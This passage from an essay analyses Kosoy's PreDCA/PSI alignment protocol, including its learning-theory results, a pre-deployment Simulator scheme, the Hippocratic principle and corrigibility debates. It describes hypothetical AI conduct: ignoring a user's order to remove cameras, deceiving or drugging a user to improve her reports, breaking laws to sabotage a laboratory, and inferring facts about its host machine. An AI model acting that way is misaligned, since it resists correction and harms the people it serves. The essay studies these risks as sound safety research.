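apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

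This is a real advance in learning theory, but the setting is very different from the protocol's. Suppose a model describes Ruth's flat with 100 yes-or-no facts, which gives 2^100 states. Because the bound depends on S³, it guarantees nothing useful until the AI has completed more than 10^90 episodes. The agent also knows the formula for its reward, whereas the AI in PSI has to work out what Ruth values. Each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. The models describe only what the agent will observe, so the agent doesn't need a bridge transform and has no user to find.

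The result helps with one problem the protocol faces, which is that no AI can hold a complete description of the world. The agent needs a true model among its hypotheses, but that model can be incomplete. For instance, a household robot's model could be precise about furniture and leave open almost everything people might do.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, leaves out actions and rewards and asks how quickly a learner can discover which outcomes are possible. One of her examples is a messaging app that learns which emojis fit a conversation. Each time, the app offers a set of emojis that must include the one the user picks and none that the true rule excludes. She proves that, depending on the class of rules, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N.

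Learning which answers are possible can take far longer than learning a single right answer. If 1,024 candidate rules each give a definite yes or no, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 10 mistakes, because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. When rules can also allow both answers, Kosoy gives an example with n rules in which the worst case is n − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 for 1,024 rules. A learner that allows both answers where only one is possible may never see evidence of its mistake, and if it wrongly excludes an answer, seeing that answer may eliminate only one rule.

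These theorems assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Kosoy treats the work as a preliminary step towards a compact language for hypotheses about the world. PSI would need such a language, so the work bears on the protocol indirectly.

Some of the theory now runs as code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, such as repeated choices between slot machines. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners.

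Aryal and colleagues also tried the agent on Newcomb's problem. The player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent found the better strategy of taking only the opaque box. This supports Kosoy's claim that the theory can represent people who act on predictions of what an agent will do, as Ruth might when she decides whether to switch on her AI. The experiment doesn't test the bridge transform or IBP's definition of an agent.

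### A proposed test and two missing theorems

In 2022, researchers planning a project on IBP and PreDCA wanted to test that definition. Kosoy welcomed their interest but thought the project extremely ambitious, since real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. She advised the group to choose one particular first step. Because of the risks, she also asked them to avoid practical systems that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much further along. The group replied that it meant to work only in a toy setting and might try to prove some of the theorems she wanted. As of October 2026, the project appears to have published no results.

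Kosoy had asked for two theorems in particular:

1. If an agent has a very high agency score g, one can infer the long-run behaviour of its utility function almost unambiguously.
2. If a second agent infers the first agent's utility function and acts on it with some advantage, such as better observations, the first agent does better in the long run than it could by itself.

The first theorem includes the word "almost" because some changes to a utility function never affect what an agent does. Suppose Ruth values a walk at 10 and a film at 4. If she valued the film at 5 on one Tuesday, her utility function would be different, but she would still go for the walk.

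In 2023 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* turned this theorem into an exact conjecture for an especially easy case, in which the observer knows the agent's prior and the agent is AIXI, which acts optimally for its utility function. The conjecture was that if the same behaviour is optimal for two utility functions, then once any history has gone on long enough, the two functions agree about everything that could follow, apart from scale and zero point. Kosoy later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

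PSI could still work with several candidate utility functions if they agreed about everything that mattered to the user. But people are much harder cases than AIXI, because their scores are finite and nobody knows their priors. If even perfect behaviour can leave the goal ambiguous in the long run, a theorem about people will need further assumptions.

The second theorem has to cover agents with finite scores, because the AI could not improve on a perfect agent with the same information. A proof would have to show that the AI's advantage outweighs the harm from its errors about the agent's goal.

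No one appears to have proved either theorem as of October 2026, even for Cartesian agents. Kosoy later reviewed *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and listed new work on subjects such as quantum mechanics, bandits and negotiation between agents, but no proof of either theorem.

The protocol depends on other unproved claims. One is the agreement conjecture, its main defence against simulators, which still lacks an exact statement. Another is that high agency scores are rare. A short program can't produce a high-scoring policy without randomness, because a policy's score can't be much greater than the length of its shortest description. But a short program that uses coin flips can easily produce policies with very long descriptions. Kosoy conjectures that such policies rarely score highly. If she is wrong, the AI might find agents in random noise.

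### Learning before deployment

Even with both theorems, the AI would have to learn about a world in which some mistakes are permanent. Suppose it faces two levers and can pull only one. In one possible world, lever A brings a reward of 1 every day from then on and lever B brings nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. If the AI pulls A, its regret after T days is T in the second world, and if it pulls B, its regret is T in the first. If it flips a coin to choose, its expected regret is T/2 in both. No strategy makes its average regret shrink towards zero in both worlds, because the AI can't go back and try the other lever.

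Learning theorists call such irreversible situations traps, and most of their guarantees assume there are none. Kosoy concludes that an agent in the real world can't, in general, learn which physical hypothesis is true. She also thinks an agent can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, even in the version of IBP without the monotonicity requirement.

Computations are different. An AI can run a program, look at the output and then run another, as long as running them does no damage. Kosoy therefore proposes that the AI learn about computations before anyone deploys it, using three parts:

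- The Simulator runs whatever computations the Learner requests, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
- The Learner chooses these computations, learns from the results and writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller is connected to the AI's sensors and actuators, and runs the program after deployment.

Suppose Ruth's AI has to decide whether to open a valve that nobody can close again. Its prior assigns probability 0.9 to one theory of how the pipes behave and 0.1 to another, but working out what either one implies takes a very long calculation. During training, the Learner has the Simulator do both calculations, which show that the pipe holds under the first theory and bursts under the second. If Ruth values success at 10 and a burst at −50, opening the valve has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the Learner writes a program that opens it.

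The AI has learned what each theory implies, but not which theory is true, and it still thinks a burst has a one-in-ten chance. With a prior of 0.2 for the second theory, opening the valve would have been worth −2, and the AI would have left it shut. Kosoy claims that learning about computations lets the AI approach the best plan for a given prior about the physical world. So the scheme lets the AI plan around traps, but it can't correct a bad prior before the AI makes an irreversible choice.

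Kosoy's formal condition for successful learning requires the AI's regret to approach zero as the computing time available for training grows. The Learner generally has to choose some of its experiments at random. Suppose it estimates how often a plan fails in a million simulated cases by checking every thousandth case. An agent that prepares for the worst has to consider that the plan might work in exactly those cases and fail in all the others. A random sample would be very unlikely to miss so many failures.

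The condition ignores side effects of the Simulator's computations, including any suffering inside a simulation. Kosoy argues that an attack during training is unlikely because the system has no observations of the outside world that could teach it how to carry one out. After deployment, any danger would come from the Controller's program, whose consequences the Learner does take into account.

The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. To plan well, the AI needs a prior that covers physics and, presumably, people and computers. A program in the Simulator might use the same kind of knowledge to infer a good deal about the machine it runs on. Kosoy acknowledges that the design would probably need a carefully shaped prior.

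The scheme also assumes that the AI already has a loss function. In PSI, the loss function would have to refer to the utility function of the user in each hypothesis, and Kosoy's notes on the scheme don't explain how to combine the two. Because the Learner doesn't observe the outside world, the program it writes has to identify Ruth after deployment, when mistakes have real consequences.

### From a definition to an algorithm

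The bridge transform alone shows how far PSI's specification is from an algorithm that could run. Checking a candidate belief requires considering every rule that maps each assignment of program outputs to an assignment. Two programs that each return 0 or 1 have four possible assignments, so there are 4^4, or 256, such rules. Ten such programs have 1,024 assignments and about 10^3,082 rules. A person's program could give a different answer to each of an astronomical number of histories, so the AI would need a method that avoids nearly all of this work.

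Kosoy thinks a feasible algorithm might approximate PSI because a learner can sometimes approach an ideal without calculating it directly. In small environments without traps, for example, fast algorithms come close to the best possible Bayesian behaviour in the long run without tracking every hypothesis.

Traps make this much harder. Even with a few simple hypotheses and no randomness, finding a policy close to the best one is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Training in a Simulator doesn't remove the difficulty, because Kosoy's argument for it assumes ample computing power. She suggests looking for algorithms that guarantee a certain fraction of the best possible value, or that start from actions known to be safe and gradually discover more.

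The AI also needs a better way to describe the world. Twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10^20 joint states, far too many to consider one by one. If the objects don't affect one another, the AI can plan for each separately and has only 200 states to consider. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a language for building models from such independent parts and from processes on different time scales. An AI can quickly calculate the best policy for any model in this language, but in 2023 Kosoy's list of future work still included a proof that the AI could learn the right model.

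She wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and still allows fast planning and learning. She considers it plausible that deep learning already works with something like this prior, although nobody has a theory that shows it. Appel and Kosoy study a much simpler setting, but their algorithm for episodic tasks isn't efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T.

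In 2023 PSI was an informal model, and Kosoy expected it to go through three more stages. The first would be a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, which might initially require only that the AI's calculations be possible in principle and later that they take polynomial time. The second would be a model that people could conceivably build if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a century to get it running. The third would be a practical design.

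No toy model of the whole protocol appears to have been published since. In her review, Kosoy said the main bottleneck for the wider programme was a shortage of competent researchers. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher, but she raised none.

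## Correction by humans and the conditions for building such a system

Engineers usually find a system's faults by using it and then fix them. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* points out that this works for machine learning because people are still the most capable agents. They can clean up the damage, change the training and try again. A superintelligent AI could stop them. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people modify it or switch it off. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long argued that powerful AI is likely to be catastrophic.

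PreDCA does not have this property, and Kosoy listed its "inherent 'incorrigibility'" among her main concerns in 2022. Once the AI is confident enough that it has found the right user, it defers to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Suppose the AI that overlooked how much Ruth values her privacy has filled her flat with cameras to manage her affairs better. When she tells it to take them down, it complies only if its version of her utility function gives enough weight to having her instructions obeyed. Otherwise it concludes that she is better off with the cameras and leaves them up.

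### Whether corrigibility is a clear enough idea

Kosoy replied that corrigibility is badly underspecified. She wasn't sure that even a perfect theory would solve the problem of corrigibility, because it might instead show that there was no such problem. She reasoned that designers want to be able to modify the AI in case they made a mistake that ruined its alignment, but a mistake could equally have ruined its corrigibility. They therefore have to assume that some parts of the design are free of mistakes, and "corrigible" has no definite meaning until they say which parts.

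Accepting correction is easy to define if the AI can be wrong only about Ruth's taste in films. But if it can also be wrong about which person is Ruth, or about what counts as an instruction to stop, it can misunderstand the correction too. Kosoy describes corrigibility as a margin of error around alignment, which lets an approximately aligned AI be good enough. She argues that if the margin had to cover every possible error, corrigibility would be the same as alignment and there would be no reason to discuss it separately.

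This shows that a corrigible design needs a stated assumption, but the assumption might be modest. Recognising that Ruth has said "stop" probably requires much less knowledge than recognising everything she wants. One reader suggested that people interested in corrigibility have this in mind and hope to secure a few simple properties first, build an AI slightly below human level, and study it while they work out the rest. Kosoy doubted that this was MIRI's motive because, in her view, MIRI expects to have no time for such study and thinks designers need a fairly good plan for a superhuman AI from the start.

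Newer work also tries to define the property. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of two papers for a conference in January 2026, claims the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility, over one step or many, even for an AI that sees only part of its environment. It also claims limits on the probability of failure when the AI learns or plans imperfectly. Kosoy asked for this kind of statement because it specifies which errors the guarantee allows. But the guarantees apply to a narrow class of objectives, and a utility function inferred from Ruth may not belong to that class.

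Kosoy's other reply was that sufficiently powerful interpretability tools, which let people read what a system is computing, could reduce the risk. Ruth's colleagues could inspect the AI's model of her and notice that it gives no weight to privacy. PreDCA is better suited to this than most designs because it is supposed to contain an explicit utility function. Still, that function ranks the outputs of programs, and someone reading it might easily fail to notice that a clause is missing.

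*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues more generally that a capable misaligned system benefits from being hard to interpret. If developers see something alarming with their inspection tools and retrain until it no longer shows, they may end up with a system whose faults the tools can't detect. Inspection would therefore help most as a check on the design before anyone gives the AI much power.

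### Doing no worse than the user would

Kosoy proposed combining PreDCA with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, to prevent catastrophic mistakes the AI might make out of ignorance. Informally, the AI shouldn't be expected, given the user's beliefs, to make things worse than if the user handled them alone. To motivate the principle, she considers a choice between running an AI that satisfies it and continuing to think about other designs. The principle implies that running the AI is at least as good from the user's point of view.

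Her formal version applies to an AI that shares one set of controls with the user and can hand them over at any time. Simplifying her notation, it requires that for every event T at which one might measure the outcome,

E_υ∼ζ [ max(0, V_υ(user, T) − V_υ(AI, T)) ] ≤ ε

υ (upsilon) is a possible universe, drawn from the AI's prior ζ. V_υ(user, T) is the expected value after T, as the user in that universe sees it, if the user keeps control, and V_υ(AI, T) is the same value if the AI follows its policy. ε is a small number. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a large gain in one universe can't make up for harm in another. The AI can always satisfy the condition by leaving everything to the user, and its task is to maximize the user's utility function while meeting this condition.

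Suppose Ruth's AI is unsure whether she minds cameras, and set ε at 1.

| | Ruth doesn't mind cameras | Ruth values her privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth manages alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI with cameras | 95 | 40 |
| AI without cameras | 85 | 85 |

If the AI assigns a probability of 0.1 to Ruth valuing her privacy, the cameras have an expected value of 89.5, and an AI that simply maximised expected utility would install them. Under the principle, the cameras' expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is over the limit, so the AI does without them. This is an improvement that doesn't depend on Ruth noticing or complaining.

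If the AI gives the privacy hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, the expected harm is 0.2 and the AI puts up the cameras. Lowering ε to 0.1 would prevent that, but a very small ε also rules out many useful plans, since almost anything might upset somebody. And if the error comes from the inference rule, every hypothesis may contain the same wrong version of Ruth, so the AI calculates an expected harm of zero. Soto's worry in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* was that human biases are systematic. The principle can protect Ruth only if the AI gives some probability to being wrong about her.

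### A version that relies on the user's reports

Kosoy also outlined a protocol that satisfies the principle without reading the user's values from their program. The user works on a task and keeps reporting how likely it is to have succeeded or failed by various dates if they continue alone. The AI learns to predict what the user would do and report. The AI could improve the reports by deceiving or drugging the user, so Kosoy counts any such corruption as a failure of the task.

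Suppose Ruth has a year to design a flood barrier. She puts her chance of eventual success at 20 per cent and her chance of failing within the next week at 0.1 per cent. The AI considers the courses of action she might take this week and picks one at random from the tenth that lead to the best reports on Sunday. Kosoy calls this quantilization. Choosing from the best tenth can make any event at most ten times as likely as it would be if Ruth acted alone, so if her 0.1 per cent is accurate, the chance of corruption is at most 1 per cent. If her chance of success rises to 25 per cent when no corruption occurs, her overall chance is at least 24.75 per cent, up from 20. The AI repeats the process each week.

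The steps have to be short because Ruth expects to fail in the long run. Her chance of failure over the year is 80 per cent, so a limit of ten times that would exceed 100 per cent and rule nothing out. Many plans that seem to succeed might actually end with Ruth sending a false report.

This protocol could catch the kind of mistake that makes the combination with PreDCA fail. If the AI's plan for the barrier involved cameras in Ruth's flat and she counted that as a failure, she would say so in her next report, and the AI would move away from that plan. Kosoy argues that such an AI would also accept modifications. To resist one, it would need a strategy that stays close to what Ruth might do herself and still ends with a favourable report from her, and such a strategy is unlikely to exist.

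All this assumes that the AI predicts Ruth well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains what could go wrong if it doesn't. A Bayesian model of a trusted person allows for unlikely actions when it is uncertain, and an AI trained to pursue a reward will exploit those actions, so it can stay close to the model and still depart from the person. If Ruth would corrupt her report one time in 1,000 but an uncertain model of her puts it at one in 20, choosing from the best tenth of the predicted actions could raise the risk to 50 per cent. Cohen and colleagues consider present systems too weak to show this failure exactly, but they found evidence in an experiment with a language model that it could matter in practice. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about the person's behaviour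 counts against an action.

The protocol also reduces the AI's performance. One critic noted that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad. Kosoy answered that someone who knows a move came from an exhaustive search can trust it without understanding it. But she conceded that an AI working in short steps wouldn't perform as well as an unconstrained one and might lose to an unaligned competitor. She offered the protocol only as a proof that the principle is feasible, and hoped for better methods.

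### Aligning an AI to a person or to a strawberry

Corrigibility is hard to define, but an AI given a small task might need less of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, uses the example of an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then does nothing else. Copying cells requires technology far beyond ours, so the AI has to be very capable. Success would show that its makers can direct it to a chosen task and make it stop afterwards.

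Kosoy thinks this is harder than aligning a sovereign, alignment researchers' term for an AI that has full freedom to act on somebody's values. As Soto explains her view, a sovereign can find Ruth and learn the values it needs from her, because she already has them. Nobody values copying one strawberry and then doing nothing for ever, so the designers of the strawberry AI would have to write that goal themselves and add corrigibility, which Kosoy regards as an unnatural property.

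Others have also found the strawberry task strange. One participant in a discussion suspected that even a well-aligned AI would fail it, because after finishing the strawberry the AI would have to do nothing while nearly two people died every second. He thought it would be much easier to make an AI that fills the future with dogs, since people who love dogs show that a mind can have such a goal. A defender of the task replied that it resembles the uses of AI he found most promising, in which a system develops one powerful technology without steering anything else. He said that people could put everything the system needs in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary.

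Pointing at a person helps define the target, but the AI still has to work out correctly what that person values. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* also describes pointing as the most compact known way to specify a human's preferences, namely as the preferences of that particular animal. The machine it describes would scan the person's brain and run the result, so nobody would have to infer a goal. Kosoy's sovereign does have to infer one, and the example of Dana's cigarettes shows how a rule could point at the right person and still get the goal wrong. A mistake in the goal would be easier to see with the strawberry, because anyone with a microscope can compare two strawberries.

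The argument for a limited AI came up again when Kosoy discussed pivotal acts. A pivotal act is a single large intervention that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, and the usual, deliberately unrealistic example is an AI that melts every advanced computer chip. One commenter said the point is to find something that works with the least advanced system possible. Kosoy replied that the systems MIRI imagines would still be far superhuman at, say, designing tiny machines, and that the reason for restricting them is the belief that restricted systems are easier to align. She believes the opposite, because she expects to align a sovereign with PSI or something like it.

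Another commenter wanted a system that could design such machines but couldn't reason about decision theory or about its own place among possible worlds. Such a system might never consider that it was in a simulation, so its designers would avoid one of PreDCA's hardest problems. But it isn't clear that anyone could keep so much ability in one field from spreading to others. The system also can't be too weak. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to be solved at some minimum level of strength, because people can't all retreat to building weak and safe systems, and that failing on the first dangerous attempt is fatal.

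The comparison depends on what happens if the designers are slightly wrong. A limited system with a faulty goal may spoil a strawberry or destroy the wrong chips, and people may still be there to try again, whereas the damage from a faulty sovereign has no such limit. Kosoy's position is therefore convincing only if her theory makes errors in the sovereign's values much less likely than errors in the limits on a narrower AI, and no theorems yet show this.

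### When CORAL would build it

Because so few people can question COSI's assumptions, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide unilaterally that they have specified alignment properly and then try to build a superintelligence. It also warns that unanticipated philosophical confusions could make it very hard to know when a mathematical specification is right.

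Kosoy replied for herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might have his own view. She hopes to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a descendant of it when four conditions hold:

1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Theoretical work has thoroughly tested the assumptions. Researchers have reduced them as far as possible to a simple and intuitive core, studied their implications in detail, and connected them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
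3. Practical work has tested them too, on scaled-down models that researchers examine with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
4. Waiting for stronger evidence isn't feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She said that CORAL welcomes thoughtful criticism and will vocally support a global moratorium that would also apply to CORAL. Without a moratorium, CORAL doesn't commit to waiting for a worldwide academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

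As written, the fourth condition restrains CORAL, which would build only if others were about to do something worse. The other three conditions would still apply, so if a rival were close to superintelligence next year and the theory were still in its present state, CORAL wouldn't build. But people who believe that a catastrophe is months away have a strong reason to decide that their theory is developed enough, and the reply names nobody outside the group who would have to agree. Tests on scaled-down models would expose many errors, but they can't show how a superintelligent model would respond to correction.

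Public calls to slow frontier development don't affect whether the fourth condition holds unless they lead to an agreement. If the other projects agreed to pause, the condition would no longer hold, and CORAL would have to wait for stronger evidence under its own rules.

### What the builders would promise everyone else

A group that builds a sovereign has to tell other people what it will do. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have criticised MIRI's proposed pivotal acts as hostile to many other parties, who might strike first. Kosoy agreed with the criticism and sketched public commitments for a group that can build an aligned AI but can't create a trustworthy international project to do it.

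The most important one, and the one she is most confident of, is not to make anyone predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. On Earth, the AI would obey international law, and local law at least where it is consistent with international law. She allowed two possible exceptions. The AI could break a law if that were absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory about to build an AI that would kill millions, if nobody could stop the laboratory in time by legal means. It could also offer prisoners facing execution or inhumane treatment a way to leave for space colonies, which it would build and open to most people on Earth.

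The AI would compensate economies that lost workers to the colonies. It would stay out of international conflicts unless it had to prevent massive violations of human rights. It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it was persuading.

One commenter noticed that the main commitment doesn't forbid punishing people who failed to help. If two such projects were competing, a bystander could then be punished by whichever one they hadn't supported. Kosoy said she had never imagined doing this and agreed that the commitments should rule out threats. The same commenter asked what evidence could show that a single project could prevent catastrophe everywhere while keeping to these rules. Kosoy answered that she doesn't need to know that in advance. She said she only needs to know that her AI is aligned, and her evidence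 would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had survived computational experiments and comparison with other sciences.

The commitments assume that the builders can ask the AI, directly or indirectly, for plans that keep to them. PSI has no separate mechanism for keeping promises, because the AI maximises its user's utility function. If Ruth is the user and she cares about keeping her word, the AI will keep it for her. If she made the promises only to stop other people from interfering, the AI will infer that too.
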